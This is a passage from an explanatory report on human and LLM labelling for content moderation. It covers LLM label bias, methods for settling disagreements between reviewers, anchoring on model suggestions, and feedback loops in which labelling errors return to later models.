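This matters when researchers ask, as they often do, whether conversations become more toxic as they go on. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so Haiku flags more harmless comments there. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise in the sample.

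Yue and Vance then considered what researchers would find with samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments. In 70% to 100% of the samples, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the crowd's about whether toxicity rose, fell or showed no clear trend. A single rater's labels differed from the crowd's in this way in 15% to 37% of the samples. The crowd's labels also clearly ranked 74 pairs of news sites by their share of toxic comments, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

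A higher kappa would not have ruled this out, because kappa does not depend on where the errors fall. In one of the study's examples, 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread. A labeller finds 80% of them, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. Its kappa is 0.58, higher than any of the LLMs achieved, yet its labels show a steady rise in toxicity that does not exist. Even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could produce anything from a clear fall to a clear rise in toxicity on the real comments.

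The evidence suggests that the crowd did not miss subtle hostility that Haiku detected. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, Haiku's false-positive rate rose just as steeply with the number of second-person words. Raters who saw the comment being answered also found no rise in toxicity with more second-person words. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the false trend larger.

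The bias was weaker on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia when Haiku applied each dataset's own definition, and a single "you" made no difference in dialogues with chatbots. A company should therefore use its own content to test an LLM and calculate separate false-positive rates for the groups it wants to compare, such as first posts and replies. Checking agreement at each level of reply would have exposed the false trend on Civil Comments.

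### Settling a 3 to 2 split

Suppose five reviewers read the speech about Emeka under the rule against demeaning content. Three pass it, and the other two, who are the only Nigerians in the group, flag it. The company's policy expert agrees with the two who flag it. The table shows what each of five methods would record.

| Method | Recorded label | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Does not violate | Both objections, and the fact that the vote was close |
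| Expert adjudication | Violates | All five votes |
| Weighting by reliability | Violates, with 88% probability in the example below | The possibility that both readings are fair |
| Keeping the distribution | 40% "violates" | Who objected and why |
| Choosing whose judgement counts | Violates, if most of the chosen people are Nigerian | The views of people who were not chosen |

Majority voting works well when reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. The gains at Pinterest were smaller. On a gold set of adult content, Tian and colleagues found that a majority of three non-expert reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026)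 reports similar gains for two policy areas, of 3.4 and 2.7 points in F1, which combines precision and recall. If reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, a 3.6-point gain would mean that single reviewers were either right about 96% of the time or hardly better than chance. If neither was true, some of their mistakes must overlap, and extra votes can't correct a mistake that most reviewers share.

Adjudication can correct mistakes that reviewers share, because the expert decides what the policy is meant to cover. Pinterest's experts settle the labels in its gold set this way, but each label is expensive, so the set is small.

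The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method of weighting by reliability in 1979. It needs several labels for each of many items, and works in a loop:

1. It takes the majority label as a first guess at the truth for each item.
2. It estimates how often each reviewer flags the apparent violations and the apparently harmless items.
3. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is a violation.
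4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the three reviewers who passed the speech catch 60% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless items, while the two who flagged it catch 90% and wrongly flag 5%. If the speech is a violation, the chance of this exact split is 0.4³ × 0.9², or about 0.052. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.9³ × 0.05², or about 0.0018. The split is about 28 times as likely if the speech is a violation. If 20% of items in the queue are violations, the probability that the speech is one is 88%. If all five reviewers had caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items, that probability would be only 15%.

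The method assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If the two Nigerian reviewers often disagree with the other three about ethnic jokes, the loop will probably rate them as unreliable and give their votes less weight. Estimating reliability from a gold set avoids rewarding reviewers simply for siding with the majority. Tian and colleagues preferred a fixed gold set to labels inferred from a statistical model.

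Keeping the full distribution of votes records the disagreement, but the company must still choose a threshold before it can act on the speech. Five votes are also too few to measure opinion well, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar reviewers who would flag the speech runs from about 12% to 77%. *PluriHarms* (2026) kept the full range of people's harm ratings and found that models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' judgments better than models of the consensus did.

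A statistic covering many items can be estimated without settling every label. Nakamura and colleagues count the ambiguous items first as violations and then as non-violations, which gives a range. If 50 of 1,000 posts clearly break the policy and another 30 are ambiguous, the violation rate is between 5% and 8%.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which the developer explicitly chooses whose judgements to use, for example a jury of eight Nigerian reviewers and four others. A model learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would judge a new item. The system repeatedly draws people from that group to fill the jury's seats, predicts their votes and combines the results. If the predicted votes followed the split over Emeka's speech, this jury would flag it by eight to four.

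Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the people who labelled a large toxicity dataset, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jurors affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better. A model predicts the jurors' votes, and it may predict poorly for a group with few members in the training data.

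Whichever method a company uses, it should store the individual votes, the reviewers' reasons and the policy version. If it stores only the majority label, it can't recover the individual votes later.

### Calibrating reviewers against the policy

A better-written policy can prevent many splits. On one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had labelled the same texts before, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. A company can guard against this by working in rounds:

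1. **Pilot the policy.** The policy team draws a random sample and adds items that a classifier scored highly or on which several LLMs disagreed. With a base rate of 0.1%, 400 random items would probably contain no violations at all. The team reports agreement separately for the two groups, because the added items are not typical.
2. **Label everything twice.** Two reviewers work alone and mark any case they are unsure about. They don't see the model's answer, because people tend to adopt its suggestions, as Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, and this can inflate agreement.
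3. **Measure before talking.** The team calculates agreement from the original labels. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) followed this order, with two experts labelling separately before a third settled the disputes.
4. **Discuss each dispute.** The reviewers work out whether one of them missed a fact, lacked context or read the rule differently.
5. **Revise the wording.** The team writes the outcome into the policy, with examples. Experts then relabel the gold set, as they do at Pinterest, to show which decisions the new wording changes.
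6. **Measure again on new items.** At least one reviewer should have missed the discussion. Otherwise agreement may rise because of what people said in the meeting, even if the written policy is still unclear.

Each reviewer also needs a separate check against the gold set, and a single accuracy score is not enough because it doesn't distinguish between types of error. Suppose two reviewers label 100 gold items, half of them violations. One catches 48 violations and wrongly flags 15 harmless items. The other catches 35 and wrongly flags 2. Both label 83% of the items correctly, but the first is too strict and the second too lenient, so they need opposite advice.

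Calibration rounds can stop when clearer wording no longer settles disputes, which may happen well short of perfect agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who scored conversations for skills such as conflict resolution had kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of calibration.

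## What happens when reviewers see the model's answer first

Reviewers do not see the model's answer in a calibration round, but they may see it in a live queue. Seeing the answer first can shift their judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. For example, if the speech about Emeka appears under the note "Likely violation, 93%", a reviewer who would otherwise have passed it may flag it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem, automation bias, as treating a system's suggestions as infallible instead of looking for evidence. This can lead to commission errors (accepting a wrong suggestion) or omission errors (overlooking something because the system didn't flag it). A reviewer makes an omission error if the model highlights the swearing in a long conversation and the reviewer misses the dangerous request further down.

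Following advice isn't always a mistake, though. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then to do it again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Researchers often describe the influence of such advice with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That is reasonable if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the first estimate. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimates influenced the specialists' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. The specialists became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Under time pressure they did this no more often,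 but they relied more on the AI and the resulting errors were larger.

### Crowd workers and suggested labels

Schroeder and colleagues measured how much a model's suggestions can change a whole set of labels. They had 410 crowd workers produce over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and local support during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a second had 200 from discussions held before Boston's 2021 mayoral election.

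The workers chose which themes applied to each excerpt, from a list of 20 for New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group had no help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a list of tags under the text, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the form. The researchers also tested the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and on the Boston excerpts.

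| GPT-4's suggested labels that were also chosen by | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous acceptance reached 38% when the answers were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not stop the suggestions from influencing them, since the overlap stayed above 80%. With Llama's suggestions, the majority overlap was 65%.

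Workers took longer when they saw suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without help, 66 seconds with highlighted answers and 78 with the plain list. The assisted screens also asked how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. Workers who had help were more confident in their answers.

### A better score for the same model

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels people had made alone and 0.79 against the labels they had made after seeing its suggestions, although its answers were the same both times. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

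Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers who don't see the model's labels correct all 100, so the company measures the model's accuracy at 90%. Reviewers who see the labels first accept 60 of the wrong ones and correct the rest, so measured accuracy rises to 96%. If the company tested last year's model with the first kind of review and this year's with the second, it would report an improvement even if the two models were identical.

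Labels influenced by a model's answer can also change what people conclude about the content. Without help, the New York workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in only 4 excerpts, fewer than any other personal motive for getting vaccinated. When they saw GPT-4's list, they found it in 19, tying it for second most common. A platform that estimated its violation rate from assisted labels could make a similar error.

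However, the labels people made alone were not necessarily right. In a preliminary exercise, workers' agreement with each other was only low to medium. They also had to keep a long list of themes in mind, so some suggestions may have reminded them of themes they had overlooked. The study had no expert answer key to separate useful reminders from anchoring. It also used crowd workers, conversation themes instead of safety violations, and models now several generations old. A current model might make better suggestions, and following them would then do less damage.

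### Professional reviewers

Suggestions have a clearer benefit in video, where reviewers rarely have time to watch everything. Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, tested two kinds of hint at Google with 400 regular video reviewers and 150 experts with more experience. The first version showed a line graph of the model's scores for seven policies along the video's timeline. A later version also marked suspicious segments for 18 policies, and reviewers could accept or reject each segment.

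Two ordinary reviewers and one expert judged each video independently, and the researchers used the expert's decision as the correct answer. On ordinary traffic, the graphs raised precision by 9.8% and recall by 1.4% compared with reviewing without hints. Adding the marked segments raised precision by a further 10% and recall by a further 5.6%. The graphs also cut review time by 20% on violating videos longer than half an hour. Adding the marked segments then increased review time by 3%, but reviewers recorded 24% more violating segments per video.

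Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of automation bias. They had set the model to catch as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of its suggested segments correct, and reviewers accepted 35% of the suggestions. That is weak evidence of careful checking, because reviewers who accepted suggestions at random could have reached the same figure. It is more reassuring that 56% of the violating segments reviewers submitted did not overlap with any suggestion, so they were still looking beyond what the model had flagged.

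The improvement in decisions is stronger evidence, but the paper describes the experts as looking beyond the hints, which suggests that they saw them too. If so, a misleading hint could have led the expert and the ordinary reviewers to the same wrong answer, and the comparison would have counted it as correct. The researchers avoided this problem when they tested the model itself by using labels made without its hints.

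*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no help, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant phrases highlighted and tagged, for example as "dehumanizing comparison". Showing the rule had no effect on speed. Tagging the phrases cut the average time of 18.1 seconds per post by 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%, enough for about 16 more posts an hour.

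The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts that broke no rule or came with a deliberately wrong explanation. This suggests that experienced moderators can use explanations without simply following them. But most of the explanations were correct and came from human annotators, because the best published model for producing them had an F1 score of only 53%. A less reliable system might save less time or mislead more people.

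Good advice can also counteract reviewers' biases. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Those who worked alone showed five biases in favour of the more powerful side. Another group saw suggestions that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgements and presented as AI output. The suggestions weakened or removed most of the biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers used only high-quality suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show what poor ones would do.

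### What the screen should show

A well-designed screen would let reviewers benefit from correct suggestions without misleading them when the model is wrong. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, though mostly outside moderation.

One option is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output immediately reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image. But those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, so they ignored most of its correct advice along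 with the wrong advice.

Another option is to show evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to fact-check sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, which resemble the cases a moderation pipeline escalates. Of nine kinds of help, only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy.

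An interface can also show reviewers arguments for and against different answers. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. For the two groups with help, the AI was wrong about one of each person's two illegal posts.

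The table shows how accurate people were when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The figures can be compared within each study but not between studies. Those from Fogliato and colleagues cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

| Study | What people saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | AI output immediately | 96% | 62% |
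| | AI output after deciding | 94% | 66% |
| Jain and colleagues | No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| | The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | One suggested law | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

In all three studies, people did best with a prominent AI answer when it was right and worst when it was wrong. The better screen therefore depends on how often the model is right. For Sekwenz and colleagues, giving both sides cost 4.7 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right, a difference that was not statistically significant, and gained 28 points when it was wrong. The two effects cancel out when

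4.7 × share of right suggestions = 28 × share of wrong suggestions

which happens when about 86% of suggestions are right. Below that, people do better with both sides. The same calculation for deciding first gives a break-even point of roughly 67%. The radiologists' AI was right on 94% of all findings, and those who saw its output immediately were indeed slightly more accurate overall.

An escalation queue is different because it collects cases that the model may have got wrong. In the test of Bachar and colleagues' routing method, only about 32% of the gpt-4o-mini answers sent to reviewers were right. Showing reviewers the model's verdict in such a queue would mislead them more often than it helped.

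Arguments on both sides take longer to read. Sekwenz and colleagues found that the median decision took 236 seconds with them and 204 with a single suggestion when the AI was right. The arguments also didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their reports. Jain and colleagues also tried showing people one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not, and found that this neither helped nor hurt compared with no assistance. This is compatible with the 28-point gain, which was measured against a single suggestion, not against people working alone. Two-sided arguments seem to prevent the harm of a wrong verdict without necessarily making people better than they would be alone.

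Showing reviewers the evidence without the model's verdict looks like the best way to start on difficult cases. For Emeka's speech, the screen could highlight the line about "African time" and show the relevant policy clause and the earlier messages. Kath and colleagues suggest using LLMs to summarize long comment threads and video transcripts for reviewers. This risks omission errors, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out.

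The benefit may not last as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of people again, the participants' accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company should test a screen on experienced staff as well as new recruits, and repeat the test from time to time.

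Deciding first also produces a label that the model's answer hasn't influenced. A company could use this first label to test the model and the final decision to settle the user's case. Since the radiologists so rarely changed their minds, it may be better to send disagreements with the model to a second reviewer.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled what short texts implied about the speaker, such as age or sex, without first seeing an LLM's answers. A senior expert then checked random samples and some of the labels that differed from the LLM's, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team did not compare this procedure with another. An LLM had helped to refine the guidelines, so it could still have influenced the labels indirectly.

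### Scores, effort and test cases

The evidence on hiding confidence scores is mixed. Jain and colleagues found that a wrong verdict shown alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, but a wrong verdict with a confidence score did. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Neither experiment involved moderation. A score is probably more useful when it varies widely and is well calibrated, but Jain and colleagues' main analysis covered only sentences with low confidence.

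A warning sign may influence people more than the confidence score that triggers it. In the X-ray study, a red triangle appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings that scored just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who decided before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. Showing the triangle at 60% but not at 59% makes a trivial difference look important. Hiding both the score and the triangle would help, although reviewers in an escalation queue would still know that the system had sent them the case for a reason.

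The effort needed to disagree can also affect how often reviewers do so. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to enter the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A moderation screen could discourage disagreement in the same way if accepting the model's label took one click but explaining a different one took several. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

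Test cases with known answers are a common check on reviewers, but none of these experiments directly tested whether such cases make people more careful. Beck and colleagues came closest, showing some participants three wrong suggestions at the start and others three right ones. This made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the next seven suggestions. But nobody told them that the early suggestions were wrong, so test cases followed by feedback might work better.

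Test cases can at least measure anchoring if they are hard enough. Schroeder and colleagues included easy questions to check that workers understood the task. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between workers with and without suggestions, although the suggestions greatly changed the labels on other excerpts. Similarly, participants in the greenhouse gas study caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules.

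A good test case therefore pairs a gold-set item with a wrong suggestion that a reviewer could easily believe. Using items with settled labels means that no user suffers if the reviewer is misled. The company can show the wrong suggestion to half the reviewers, chosen at random, and no suggestion to the others:

anchoring effect = error rate with the wrong suggestion − error rate with no suggestion

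Suppose a company gives the same case to two groups of reviewers and shows an incorrect model answer only to the first group. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second get the case wrong, seeing the model's answer has added 25 percentage points of error. The company would also need to run the test with correct model answers, to find out how much accuracy it would lose by hiding them.

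## How review errors return to the moderation model

When a model's wrong suggestion leads a reviewer to the wrong answer, the company stores that answer as a label. Engineers may train the next model on that label, and the new model then helps decide which cases reviewers see and what suggestions they get. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model influences human labels and those labels train or test the next model.

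### One turn of the loop

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that contains most of the steps in this feedback loop. A large model labels about 200,000 videos a day for problems such as clickbait and sexually suggestive content. The system uses two thresholds to accept the labels the model is confident about and send the other videos to human annotators. TikTok uses the resulting labels to estimate how common each problem is and to train smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the live platform and help decide which videos to demote or remove.

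Suppose the large model confidently mistakes a regional style of dress for sexual suggestiveness. No annotator sees the video unless a quality check selects it, so the smaller model learns from the wrong label and flags similar clothes. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing languages. Their most advanced labeller wrongly flagged 8.6% of harmless videos as sexually suggestive overall, but 13.2% in the language group where it performed worst. The company trained its first labelling model on human labels, so a labeller's errors would return to its own training only if the company retrained it on labels it had helped to produce.

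Wrong labels can also affect the next model without entering its training data, for example by changing the threshold for removing posts. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts, and engineers use their labels to check 100 removed posts, 90 of which are violations. The reviewers will label only about 63 of the 100 as violations. Engineers who see a precision of 63% instead of 90% will probably raise the threshold, and the system will then miss more violations.

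Review errors can also reach the model through its prompt. An LLM that reads the policy directly, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes, needs no labelled training set, but stored human decisions can still influence it. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that retrieves past cases resembling a new post and counts each one that is similar enough as a vote. Twenty senior moderators label the first cases in five rounds, and a batch passes only if a double-blind review of a random 10% finds more than 95% agreement. Later cases come from live moderation logs, and moderators check a sample of them. A wrong label in the case library affects similar posts immediately, without retraining, though a correction takes effect just as quickly.

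Test sets are a third route for reviewer errors, which are hard to notice there. If the same reviewers label 1,000 test items, 200 of them violations, they will get 68 wrong. A perfect model would then score 93.2%, and a model that repeated all their mistakes would score 100%. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar circularity in research on Perspective API. Test sets for toxicity usually derive from the annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training labels, so a high score shows only that the classifier follows the scheme.

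### Random and one-sided errors

How much damage the loop does depends on the kind of error. Random errors are the mildest. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of violations and 10% of harmless posts, with no pattern to their mistakes. If a post has a true probability p of being a violation, the probability that a reviewer labels it one is

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

The labelled violation rate is 50% exactly when the true rate, p, is 50%, so a model fitted to these labels still puts its decision boundary in the right place, but it needs more data to find it. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, two kinds of post with true violation rates of 60% and 40% have labelled rates of 58% and 42%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many labels as it would without errors. If reviewers were wrong 30% of the time, it would take more than six times as many.

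Random errors do more harm when violations are rare. In a random sample of 100,000 messages with 100 violations, a 10% error rate produces 90 correct "violates" labels and 9,990 wrong ones. With enough data, a model might still rank messages in the right order, but a violation rate calculated from those labels would be about 100 times too high.

One-sided errors move the line itself. For the reviewers who miss 30% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts, the probability of a "violates" label is

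0.70 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

which reaches 50% only when p is about 71%. A post that is 65% likely to break the policy gets a score of about 46%, and a system with a threshold of 50% leaves it up. More data won't help, because the model is learning the labels accurately. The table shows where the 50% line falls for other combinations.

| Violations missed | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | True probability at which the model reaches 50% |
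|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 1% | 71% |
| 1% | 30% | 29% |
| 35% | 19% | 67% |

The last row uses the error rates that Yue and Vance measured for Claude Haiku 5.5 on news comments. The line moves in the lenient direction even though Haiku flagged far too many comments. The calculation assumes that the labeller is equally likely to err on every harmless comment, but Haiku erred far more often on those with many uses of "you". A model trained on Haiku's labels could learn to score such comments above 50% even when they were certainly harmless.

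An LLM's errors are also unlikely to cancel out across projects. Kath and colleagues cite work that found the biases in LLM labels pointed in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

One-sided errors return in every round, but they don't grow by themselves. If reviewers with the same habits label a new random sample each year, the line stays at 71%. It moves further only if the model also affects which posts the reviewers see or how they label them.

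### What the model confidently allows

Selective labels are labels that exist only for the items a system selected for review. They caused the failure of the optimistic routing rule that Lykouris and Weng tested, and they can mislead engineers who measure a model's accuracy.

Suppose a service handles a million messages, 1,000 of which are violations. In 400 of these, people offer drugs in familiar words, and in 600 they use a new code word. The model gives the coded messages very low scores, so none of them goes to review. A test set drawn from reviewed messages can include the 400 but none of the 600. If the model flags 380 of the 400, its recall appears to be 95%, while its true recall is 38%. Retraining on reviewed messages doesn't help, because no message with the code word has a label. If engineers treat unreviewed messages as harmless, they add 600 wrong labels to the training data.

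Statisticians can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case, but only if the sample includes some examples of each kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition rarely holds when people consistently screen out the same cases. A filter with a fixed threshold creates the same gap. The model can only extrapolate to the missing cases, and nobody can measure its accuracy on them. Its confidence can't replace that measurement, because the cases went unlabelled as a result of that confidence.

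Reweighting can fail even when every kind of case has some labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) deals with selection that depends partly on facts missing from the data. For example, moderators might choose to review posts by people they remember from an earlier dispute, without recording why. The reviewed posts would then contain more violations than unreviewed posts that look identical in the data, and adjusting for the recorded features would not remove the difference.

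The choice of what to review can also reinforce itself. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 proof that if a city sends police only in proportion to the crime they discover, all of them eventually go to the area whose crime rate was slightly higher to begin with. A platform that assigned reviewers in proportion to the violations they found could likewise end up sending them all to a queue with a 6% violation rate and getting no labels from one with a 5% rate. Reserving some reviews for learning, as Lykouris and Weng do, prevents this.

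### Labels that repeat the model's view

A model can also influence the label on a case that a person reviews. Crowd workers adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. A voting rule can have a similar effect even if annotators never see the model's answer.

In TikTok's procedure for clickbait, when the model is unsure about a video, an annotator labels it too. If the annotator agrees with the model, the label stands. If not, a second annotator decides. The model's label is therefore final whenever the two annotators would have disagreed with each other.

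Suppose each annotator is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Two annotators would then disagree on 32% of videos. If the model breaks these ties, the final label is wrong 36% of the time when the model is wrong and 4% of the time when it is right, compared with about 10% for a majority of three annotators. A model that errs as often as a person therefore makes the labels no worse on average. But it tends to repeat the same mistake on similar videos, while mistakes vary between annotators. Chen and colleagues noticed this consistency when they considered using several models as voters. A second or third model often gave the same label as the first, so it added little.

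Adam and colleagues simulated what happens when a model's mistakes become its training labels. Using hospital records as their main dataset, they trained a model on a few years of data to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours, then updated it every year until 2019. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation recorded a death, as might happen if doctors believed the prediction and stopped treatment. The moderation equivalent is a reviewer who accepts every wrong flag.

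The models became worse at predicting the true outcomes, but such a model can appear stable or even improving when it is measured against the recorded outcomes. When the initial false-positive rate was 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simpler method that is less able to fit wrong labels. At 10%, model complexity made no clear difference.

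The model also held up better when people corrected a random half of its false positives than when a stricter threshold halved their number. A stricter threshold removes mistakes near the cutoff but leaves the most confident ones, while random corrections reach both. On an income dataset, frequent updates did no extra harm as long as the engineers kept all the old data. They did considerable harm when each update discarded the oldest examples, because this eventually removed the clean labels from before deployment.

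Mistakes of this kind are also harder to find than random ones. Adam and colleagues tried three methods of detecting wrong labels. On a credit-risk dataset, none did better than chance at finding the labels the model had corrupted.

The simulation assumes that people accept every false positive, except in the runs where they correct some, but real annotators vary. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested suggestions from a model that researchers updated with each annotator's own labels. The suggestions adapted to the annotators, but this did not consistently raise acceptance rates. One of the highest rates in the second round came from an annotator whose suggestions had changed relatively little. The experiment was too short to show the effect of many updates.

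### How large the bias can grow

A simple calculation shows how influenced labels add up. Let a be the share of labels that copy the model, and let the remaining labels come from people whom the model hasn't influenced. Let d be the bias that each round of training adds, for example because the model flags 11% of posts when its training labels flag 10%. If each round uses only new labels, then

next model's bias = a × current model's bias + d

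The bias stops growing when the two sides are equal, which happens at

final bias = d / (1 − a)

The table shows the model's bias in percentage points when d is one point and the first model has only that one point of bias.

| Share of labels that copy the model | First model | Third model | Tenth model | Final bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
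| 95% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 20 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | No limit |

The first few rounds are a poor guide to where the bias will end up. The third models in the last two rows are almost equally biased, but the bias settles at 20 points in one row and never settles in the other.

TikTok's figures allow a rough estimate of *a*. Its labeller cut human work on clickbait by 52%, so roughly that share of labels came straight from the model. With the 20% annotator error rate assumed above, the model's vote would also decide 32% of the rest, so *a* would be about 0.67. If the company retrained the labeller on these labels alone, the final bias would be about three times what one round adds.

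The calculation treats d as constant, which it may not be. It also measures bias against the labels of uninfluenced reviewers, so if those reviewers miss 30% of violations, their error is in addition to the calculated bias.

### A proof that the bias has a limit

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved a similar result for training sets that keep growing. Their motivating example was photographs on the internet, some tagged by people and some by a model, which developers later collect to train the next model. Training starts with human labels only. In each round, people label m new items and the latest model labels k others. Engineers add both groups to all the earlier data and train again.

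The proof depends on how closely a model reproduces the overall frequencies in its training labels. If the labels mark 10% of posts as violations and the model marks 11%, the calibration error is one point. (This is a different use of "calibration" from the one that compares a model's confidence with its accuracy.) If the error at the start is δ, then the average difference between the model's labels and the original human ones never exceeds

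(m + k) / m × δ

The limit is 2δ when half the new labels copy the model and 5δ when 80% do. These multiples match those in the simple calculation because k / (m + k) is the share of new labels that copy the model.

Keeping the old data slows the bias's approach to its limit but doesn't lower the limit. Suppose a training set starts with 50,000 human labels and gains 5,000 labels a round, 80% of them from the model, with a constant calibration error of one point. After 90 rounds, the set is ten times its original size and the bound allows a bias of about 2.5 points, half the limit. If each round trained only on its new labels, the bias would come within half a point of the limit in about 11 rounds.

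The theorem has strict conditions, and moderation can break most of them.

| Condition | How moderation can break it |
|---|---|
| The new human labels follow the same pattern as the original ones | The policy changes, or reviewers see the model's answers |
| The items always come from the same distribution | Topics change, and users reword posts to get past the filter |
| The model labels a random selection of items | The system keeps the model's label where the model is confident and sends the rest to people |
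| The calibration error stays within δ for any pattern of labels on those items, and doesn't increase as the data grow | Engineers usually measure the error only on the first model, which can understate it |

The proof also assumes a fresh draw of the whole training set in every round. Taori and Hashimoto expect this assumption to matter little when datasets are large. Their limit applies to the average over repeated runs, so a single run can exceed it.

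### What happened in the experiments

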